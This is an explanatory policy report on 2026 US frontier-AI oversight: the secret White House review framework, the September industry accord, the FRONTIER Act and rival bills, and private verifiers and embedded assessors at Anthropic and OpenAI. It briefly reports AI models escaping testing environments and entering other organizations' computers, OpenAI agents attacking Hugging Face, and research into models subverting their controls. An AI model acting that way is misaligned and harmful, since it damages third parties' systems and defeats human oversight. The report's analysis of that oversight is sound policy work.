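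Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that challenges abuses of executive power in court, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies to make them disclose the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind the system (Protect Democracy (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages within two weeks. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

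In the next response, on 30 October, the national cyber director's office withheld all 30 records it had found, although the government and the plaintiffs had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The index also lists a May draft of an executive order on AI security that includes discussion of officials' legal authorities.

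The government cited three exemptions for the framework, which cover classified information, material that other statutes protect, and internal or privileged communications. There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which skills worry the NSA. But Trump's order calls for classifying only the tests, not the framework, and it is hard to see how knowing the qualifications for a trusted partner, or how to appeal a decision, would help an attacker.

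Outsiders cannot check much of what supporters say about the system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company outside the group may not know the answers any better than the public does.

### The accord of 29 September

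By September the worry had moved from what people might do with AI models to what the models did by themselves. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from testing environments and entered other organizations' computers, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Trump responded by inviting the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a pledge.

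The signers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

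- Internal controls track a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep the model from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
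- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord covers more than the June order, which deals only with hacking ability. It also addresses the failures that had just occurred, since a company's model can pass a government test and the company can still lose control of it in its own laboratory. But the accord gives the government no role in the audits. Auditors report to the company's board, and officials would learn of a bad report only if the company chose to tell them or another law required it.

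Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had just signed, told reporters that it was only "a start." Earlier voluntary commitments provide some evidence about whether companies keep promises like these.

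Responsibility within the government was still spread among several offices. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced a few days later, was also to include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department runs the clearinghouse, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

### Is this licensing?

Conner charges that these steps together amount to a licensing system. The administration decides which models need review, who gets them early and when the public may have them, without published standards or authority from Congress. In June, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had similarly called the ban on Anthropic's models "the worst version" of licensing. Officials had acted after the launch, without a formal test or any warning to customers.

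The administration denies that it licenses anything, and the June order disclaims the power to do so. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation."

The order's wording partly supports the administration's position. Section 3(c) provides only that the section on frontier models does not authorize licensing, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers alone. Conner calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of Section 3(c), but Commerce relied on export-control law. Some lawyers consider that law a "strained fit," in the words of an essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog. Officials cannot use the order to demand a license, but it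 does not stop them from using another law to much the same effect, so it protects developers less than they might suppose.

Anthropic released Fable without the government's approval and lost it three days later, while OpenAI held its model back and waited for approval. OpenAI's case looks much more like licensing, even though no law required the company to wait. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and outsiders can't see whether officials have since asked other companies for delays.

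Most of the critics do not object to the power itself. Conner concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer says the government should be able to block dangerous releases. These critics want Congress to say when officials may use the power, and Conner also wants public disclosure and court review.

Conner warns that without such rules, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner has no evidence that either has happened. If the rules were published, a rejected company could at least show that officials had not followed them.

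Four days before the action against Anthropic, Heath raised a different worry. Leading developers might like the arrangement because they help write its terms and would be natural trusted partners, while smaller rivals would have to seek the government's favor. One law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies early. Heath assumed that the system depended on companies' willing cooperation and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to make it mandatory without a statute. After 12 June, the assumption about cooperation looked doubtful, and the one about the courts was weaker because the department had found a statute to cite.

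Supporters of voluntary review could answer that the whole policy should not be judged by a hurried response to one alarming model. Officials have had a framework to follow since August, and a company that takes part in the review may never face an export order. Publishing the parts of the framework that contain no secrets could make that case more convincing.

The James Madison Institute's warning about choke points is a harder problem for supporters of voluntary review. The institute was arguing against a licensing law, but its warning applies at least as well to informal approval, which the next president will inherit with no limits from Congress on its use.

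## The case for binding federal oversight

Many critics of the White House's voluntary review accept that officials should be able to stop a dangerous model, but want Congress to specify when. Supporters of binding federal oversight also want a statute that sets requirements for every developer of frontier models and creates an office to check compliance. These supporters include Representatives Lori Trahan, Jay Obernolte, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and groups ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They disagree on many details, and most of all on state laws.

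Supporters of binding oversight first argue that only Congress can bind every developer. Voluntary review covers only the companies that choose to take part, and any of them can withdraw when it has something to hide. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, declined to sign the September accord. A federal statute would apply to every company that offers a frontier model in the United States, regardless of its executives' relationship with the president. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said when she and two colleagues published a plan for a bill.

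Congress also controls funding. A president can tell CAISI to test more models, but only Congress can increase its budget or establish it in law so that the next administration cannot rename or dissolve it.

A statute can also benefit developers by setting deadlines for officials as well as companies and by letting a company appeal to a judge. In June 2026 Anthropic lost the use of two models for nineteen days, and there was no set procedure for getting them back.

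### The coalition letter of 16 September

Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, on 16 September 2026, while senators were working on an AI framework. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, lists the least that the signers would accept:

- The government, and not the companies, sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
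- Independent evaluators examine the models and how companies develop them, and developers cannot refuse.
- Federal law is a floor, so states can add stricter rules.

The signers also say that whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots "deserve Congress's attention," but do not make them conditions. The individual signers include Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

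The letter cites that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into other computers, and the accounts of whistleblowers. Its signers write that it "should now be clear" that advanced AI poses catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks. Nobody died in the incidents, so they are weak evidence of existential risk. They are much better evidence for the letter's demand for outside checks, because a company whose model gets into a stranger's computers has failed at something it told the public it could do, and the public usually learns of the failure from the company itself.

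The first demand, that the government set safety thresholds, goes furthest. California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own thresholds and hold the developer to them. If the government set the thresholds, a developer could no longer make compliance easier by promising less, but officials would have to know what a safe threshold is.

On the day of the letter, members of the House were pressing their own leaders, as *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of bills across both chambers. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

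### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most complete attempt so far to write such a law. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 after revising their June draft. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The table is based on the bill text that Trahan's office published.

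| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing used to train a model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue over the past three years | No minimum | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the past three years | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
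| Duties added at this tier | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular reports on risks from models used in-house | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Largest civil penalty for neglecting these duties | $1 million per violation per day | Same, plus $10,000 a day for failing to register | Same |

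The computing total includes both the initial training run and later training. If a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that was trained with 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer. A definition that excluded later training would leave out a growing share of what makes models capable.

The spending test covers some laboratories that California's revenue test does not. A developer that has earned $60 million in three years and spent $1 billion is "large" under the federal bill, but would be far below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product would still be in the federal bill's lowest tier. So would a company with high revenue that had spent only $900 million on AI, although California would require it to publish a safety framework.

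The new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise all these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The sponsors tell the under secretary to consider more efficient training methods, but efficiency is a reason to lower a computing threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the office would have to ask Congress for a new law.

Every frontier developer must publish a report with the results of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a model. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it gives reasons and sends the full version to the under secretary. If a developer releases a model confidentially to a few customers for security reasons, it can delay the public report as long as the under secretary receives the report on time.

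The bill defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which count the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt. The federal bill counts both even if no one is hurt. A developer whose agent escaped from a test and entered another company's network would probably have to report it within 72 hours. If someone's life or safety were in immediate danger, the developer would have only 24 hours to report it and would have to tell law enforcement.

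The framework is the main duty of a large developer. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for it within 180 days of enactment, which partly meets the letter's first demand. But the developer would still identify its own risk thresholds, as in California. The developer would have to follow the framework once published, and the Justice Department could sue if it did not.

The bill requires a framework to cover protecting model weights from theft, but not keeping a model inside its testing environment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's six sponsors, wanted to add containment rules after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He also pressed for a committee markup in September.

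Fines could be much larger than under the state laws, because each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that went thirty days without a required framework could owe $30 million, ten times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. State attorneys general who sign up could receive the incident reports and sue under the federal law, so states could enforce it even if an administration preferred not to. A suit by the Justice Department would take precedence over theirs.

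ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the under secretary. But the under secretary would not have to review the report, the bill would not protect the employee from dismissal, and the channel would not cover a broken promise that had not yet caused an incident.

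The sponsors also left the new office short of money. It could charge large developers enough to cover the cost of registering them, but Congress would have to fund incident reviews and verifier licensing separately. The bill therefore does only part of what its supporters say a statute can do.

### How the government could stop a model

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power reaches a developer's own use of a model and its further training, as well as public release. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or features. The procedure has five steps:

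1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves the developer with a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary states in writing that the danger is too close to wait.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary has to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer the information behind the order, and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
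3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. To keep the model restricted, the secretary has to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which has to set a schedule within ten days, and can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

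The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. A developer can also ask the secretary at any time to lift the order, and the secretary has 14 days to answer. The secretary must lift it once the developer meets the order's conditions or the danger has passed.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order. People who willfully disobey could go to prison for up to ten years, which may worry executives at a very rich company more than the fine.

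An order also covers models derived from the original, including fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on its answers. It binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer. It apparently would not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model's weights, so the power would have little effect on an open model after release.

The July bill does much less about dangers that are serious but not imminent. Suppose a licensed verifier finds that a very large developer's precautions against biological weapons are inadequate and recommends changes. The developer has to say in writing what it will do about them and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report, which may embarrass it. But if it replies that it will do very little, the bill does not require it to make the changes, and officials could not order it to.

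### The clause on state law

States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning public disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reports. They would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases. In the section-by-section summary, Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models.

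The word "new" makes this less certain than the summary suggests. Lawyers could argue that an obligation California imposed in 2025 is not new, or that "new" means any duty beyond those in the federal act. The sponsors clearly intended the second reading, but a court would start with the text.

Timing is a bigger problem. The clause has no delayed start date, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill, but large developers would not have to publish their federal frameworks until a year later. Verifiers would start even later, because the office would first have to write rules and license them. In the meantime, Californians could lose the disclosures they get now, with nothing to replace them.

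The clause is also oddly selective, because it displaces disclosure and audit rules, the mildest kinds of regulation, but does not clearly displace stricter ones. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that their own developers considered unreasonably dangerous, and Governor Gavin Newsom now wants emergency authority to shut models down in California. Neither measure is a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule. Section 8 makes the emergency procedure the only way to stop a model on these grounds, but that limit applies only to federal officials. Read literally, the July bill might void California's publication rule and leave room for a California shutdown order, which is surely the opposite of what companies that want one national standard would choose.

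The sponsors may have accepted this because groups such as Public Knowledge would support the bill only if the clause was narrow. But even a narrow ceiling falls short of the position in the September letter, which Public Knowledge also signed. The group may have thought the July bill worth backing and still hoped for better terms from the Senate.

### Trahan's revisions of 19 November

Sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of what she called her updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. She made three main changes.

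The first makes the federal rules a floor, so states could keep or pass stronger laws. That would meet the coalition's third demand and mostly solve the timing problem, since state laws could stay in force while the federal office was getting started.

The second is a power to issue corrective orders, which fills the gap between a verifier's advice and an emergency shutdown. Officials could order a developer to fix a weakness before it became an imminent danger. They would probably use this power more often than the emergency one, because secretaries will hesitate to suspend a product with hundreds of millions of users.

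Trahan also proposed an Office of AI Security. If Congress funds it, the office would be better able to write rules on short deadlines than the single under secretary in the July bill.

The bill may lose its Republican supporters over the floor. When Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the July version, his office presented it as a uniform national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations." A floor permits that patchwork. Trahan accepted limits on state law in June, when Republicans controlled the House and a Democratic bill could not move without the support of at least one Republican. From January she needs Republicans less in the House, but she still needs their votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and then President Trump's signature.

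### The rival bills

Reps. Jacobs (D-California), Maloy (R-Utah) and Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revisions. Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling." It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

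Maloy's support shows that a federal floor can attract at least one Republican. She praised the bill because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." The Trump administration had helped defeat an AI bill in Utah. The three were still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments, so the details may change. Their plan and Trahan's are now similar enough that a committee could merge them.

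In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that maintain nuclear weapons, to test advanced models. Developers could not deploy a model without taking part in the program and giving the department what it asked for, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress and consider options as drastic as nationalization if superintelligence seemed near.

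The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires models to be tested before release, but not to pass. A later law would decide what should happen to models that do badly. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal instead lets developers release models without a government test and gives officials the power to stop them afterward.

| Proposal | Who enforces it | Power over models | State law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce Department, Justice Department and participating state attorneys general | Emergency suspension for an imminent catastrophic risk | Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
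| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revisions | New Office of AI Security | Corrective orders | Floor |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Federal government | Emergency power against serious and immediate danger | Floor |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | No deployment without taking part in federal tests | No preemption clause |

Senate Democrats have also proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board with a legal right to 45 days of access to advanced models. Trump's June order provides for 30 days of voluntary access. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, blocked the bill.

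Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, issued a framework of her own in October. Until there is a statute, though, even senators who want one have to ask the White House to act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* describes a letter in which she and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged Jay Clayton and Michael Kratsios to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to the threat of AI-assisted hacking.

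### Why the Senate has not agreed

Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, tried to negotiate a duty of care, but the talks stalled. Under a duty of care, a judge or jury usually decides after harm occurs whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. Many Democrats like this approach because it applies to dangers that no regulator thought to list. Cruz maintains that existing law already covers most harms, and a broad duty of care would conflict with the White House framework of March 2026, which seeks to limit developers' liability.

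Preemption probably made the talks harder. Republicans who accept a federal duty usually want it to override state rules in return. Most Democrats would not give up state laws for a standard whose strength depended on how courts later interpreted "reasonable." A list of specific duties, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is easier to trade for preemption because both sides know what it requires.

Senators have also disagreed over whether to create a select committee on AI, a special panel outside the regular committees. The case for one is that oversight of AI is divided among committees. Under the FRONTIER Act alone, the commerce secretary would have to send emergency orders to four committees of Congress, none of which oversees the military or the intelligence agencies. A single panel could build expertise and hear secret evidence on the whole subject.

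A select committee would also take attention and perhaps power away from the regular chairs, who will soon include Democrats who have waited years for the job. Many select committees can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. A committee of that kind could hold excellent hearings, but the bills would still wait in Commerce and Judiciary. Giving it power over legislation would solve that problem but strengthen the chairs' objections.

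In the House, the new majority has a simpler path. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, which has had the FRONTIER Act since July, and Frank Pallone is in line to lead the committee. Every bill of the current Congress expires in January, so the sponsors can start again with the November terms instead of amending the July text. Democrats on the House AI commission rejected preemption in June, and a floor removes their main objection. The House may well pass such a bill, which would then need sixty votes in the Senate unless the new majority changed the rules.

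### Would it slow down releases?

Opponents warn that federal oversight would delay new models and let Chinese companies catch up. This objection applies much more to some of these bills than to others. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs no approval before releasing a model and can publish its report the same day. Audits are yearly, regardless of when models launch. Obernolte answers that the bill confines its heavier duties to "the largest developers and most advanced models" and gives companies clear rules.

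The definition of a "substantial modification" could still cause some delay. A developer has to publish a new report when it makes a significant change to how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If the under secretary interpreted "substantial modification" strictly, a company that updates its product every week could have to file reports constantly instead of every few months. A loose interpretation could let a model gain dangerous abilities without anyone reassessing it.

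The objection applies more directly to mandatory testing. If officials get 45 days with a finished model that the developer could otherwise have released at once, testing delays the release by 45 days. If officials begin while the developer is still running its own tests, the delay may be close to zero. A sponsor could shorten the delay by having the 45 days begin when a developer completes its main training run. Supporters can also point out that informal review causes delays too. OpenAI waited twelve days in June for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and no law specified when the wait would end.

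### Could a president abuse the power?

A government that can block models could use that power to punish their makers. A president could have the commerce secretary suspend a chatbot for giving embarrassing answers, or hold back one company's model until a friendlier company had released its own. The James Madison Institute made this argument against licensing in May, and the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic has since made it more plausible.

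The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply by pointing to its procedural limits. The secretary would have to give reasons, produce evidence and tell Congress about every order within three days. The secretary could not follow a provisional order with another on the same facts. Most important, the emergency section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials tried to do so under another law, the developer could ask a court to stop them. The bill would therefore take away some of the informal power that the White House used in 2026.

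That protection is limited because it depends on the reason officials give. An administration could cite the danger of exports to China instead of a catastrophic risk and claim that the section does not apply. Whether a court believed the administration would depend on the evidence.

The first 45 days are the weakest part of the design. The secretary is a political appointee, chooses the official who runs the hearing, and can overrule the under secretary. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, so a secretary who publishes none can avoid the assessment. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a judge may never rule on whether the evidence justified it. The public might not see the order either, because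 the bill requires publication only of final orders.

A 45-day suspension would be longer than the time Anthropic's models were offline in June, and could do lasting damage to a company about to launch a product or sell shares, even if the government was wrong. The sponsors have a reason for keeping judges out at first, since a court order that released a truly dangerous model could not be undone. But they could let a judge review a provisional order within a week while leaving it in force, and require the secretary to publish a redacted version of the order. Either change would make abuse harder and do little to hinder the response to a real emergency.

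Jacobs and her colleagues promise "due process" and a "targeted" emergency power in the SAFE AI Act. Those are the right aims, but the FRONTIER Act shows how much depends on the clauses that carry them out. Such clauses also affect the FRONTIER Act's chances of becoming law. Trump has said that he does not want to license AI models, yet his administration has stopped one company's models and delayed another's without a statute written for the purpose. Signing the FRONTIER Act would give him a clearer power to stop or delay models, but would take away some of his freedom to decide when and how.

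## The case for private auditors and liability in court

Federal oversight needs officials who understand frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for developers or research groups. Some supporters of strict rules therefore want to rely on people other than federal officials. Fathom and its allies want government-licensed private experts to inspect developers. Others would leave more to the courts, because they expect developers to take more care to avoid harm if they have to pay for it.

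### How licensed verification works

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets," in which AI developers pay government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball, who compares the idea to bank supervision, has argued for a similar system, and Fathom turned his version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government is too slow to keep up with AI and that nobody should trust companies to evaluate themselves.

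Under the scheme:

1. A legislature sets the safety outcome it wants and authorizes an official, such as the state attorney general, to license independent verification organizations (IVOs).
2. Each IVO develops technical criteria for judging whether a company has achieved that outcome.
3. A developer hires an IVO, which examines the company and decides whether to certify it.
4. The official can withdraw the license of an IVO that does poor work.

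Certification is voluntary in Fathom's proposal. Companies would want it as a "gold standard" seal of approval and, under some bills, for the protection it would give them in court.

California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a body accredited by the attorney general. SB 813 failed this session, AI Frontiers reported, but in September Newsom signed a separate bill, backed by Fathom, on certifying evaluators. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification there would help a company defend itself in court but would not make it immune. Virginia has only ordered a study, under two laws that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

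Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a one-day role-play in which Fathom rehearsed the process with Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. The participants worked through two cases, a model that writes insecure code and one that encourages self-harm. Both are easier to assess than catastrophic risk, because a tester can prompt the model thousands of times and count the bad answers.

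### What a verifier could do under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require developers in its top tier to undergo verification. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff.

The IVO would then judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people has an expected loss of 100 lives. An IVO that expected the model to save 1,000 lives through medical research could approve it, while a more skeptical IVO could reject it on the same test results. The under secretary for AI security would set minimum requirements for assessments, but private experts would still make a partly political judgment.

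They would at least have good information. A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to its systems and staff. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to respond to recommendations, and the IVO another seven to say whether the response was adequate. An imminent catastrophic risk would trigger the 72-hour referral to the commerce secretary.

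The under secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's work. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception would give IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

### The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to a trial of this system is the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors in the second half of 2026. Before that, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught that summer's incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

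On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in them.

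METR had already been working at Anthropic since August. Its first assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative."

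METR's access still gave the public new information. In August Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR read the confidential version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower figure.

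Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, however. On 4 December Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report. In its letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September too. The program in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, is narrower. It has four assessors:

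- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
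- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

Each assessor negotiated its own terms. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The next table compares Transluce's terms at OpenAI, taken from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with METR's at Anthropic and those of an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

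| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs |
| Payment | None for the first assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | The developer would typically pay |
| Redactions | Anthropic decides, within set categories | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information | Only for listed reasons, and the under secretary can review them |
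| Unreleased models | Covered in the first assessment | Transluce can study at least one but cannot publish the results | The IVO must assess risks from internal use |
| Who can see the full findings | Anthropic and METR | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The Commerce and Justice Departments |

METR and Transluce can both say publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions. This is useful, but readers learn only that something important is missing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could read the redacted text.

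Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time." An IVO would have a legal right of access to records and staff from the start.

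### Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

AI Frontiers objects that under most of these plans developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. An IVO that gives a client a failing result may lose that client, and other developers may hear about it. Fathom expects competition among IVOs to produce better tests, but competition could also produce more lenient ones.

Research on other industries gives the objection considerable support. Until the 1970s, investors paid the agencies that rate the safety of bonds, but then the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's followed a few years later, in 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds in the years between, and that its ratings rose to match after it switched.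 The increases were mostly in bonds that brought in higher fees or had weaker credit.

The evidence on financial auditors is more mixed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Yet a 2002 study by Mark DeFond and colleagues found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. This is likely because auditors also fear lawsuits and losing their reputation.

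The FRONTIER Act would remove most of an IVO's fear of lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe after an IVO had assessed it, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have worried that nobody would become an IVO if one mistake could bankrupt it. But the immunity would leave an IVO with little to lose except its license and its reputation, and its reputation may suffer too late to matter if the catastrophes it is supposed to prevent are rare.

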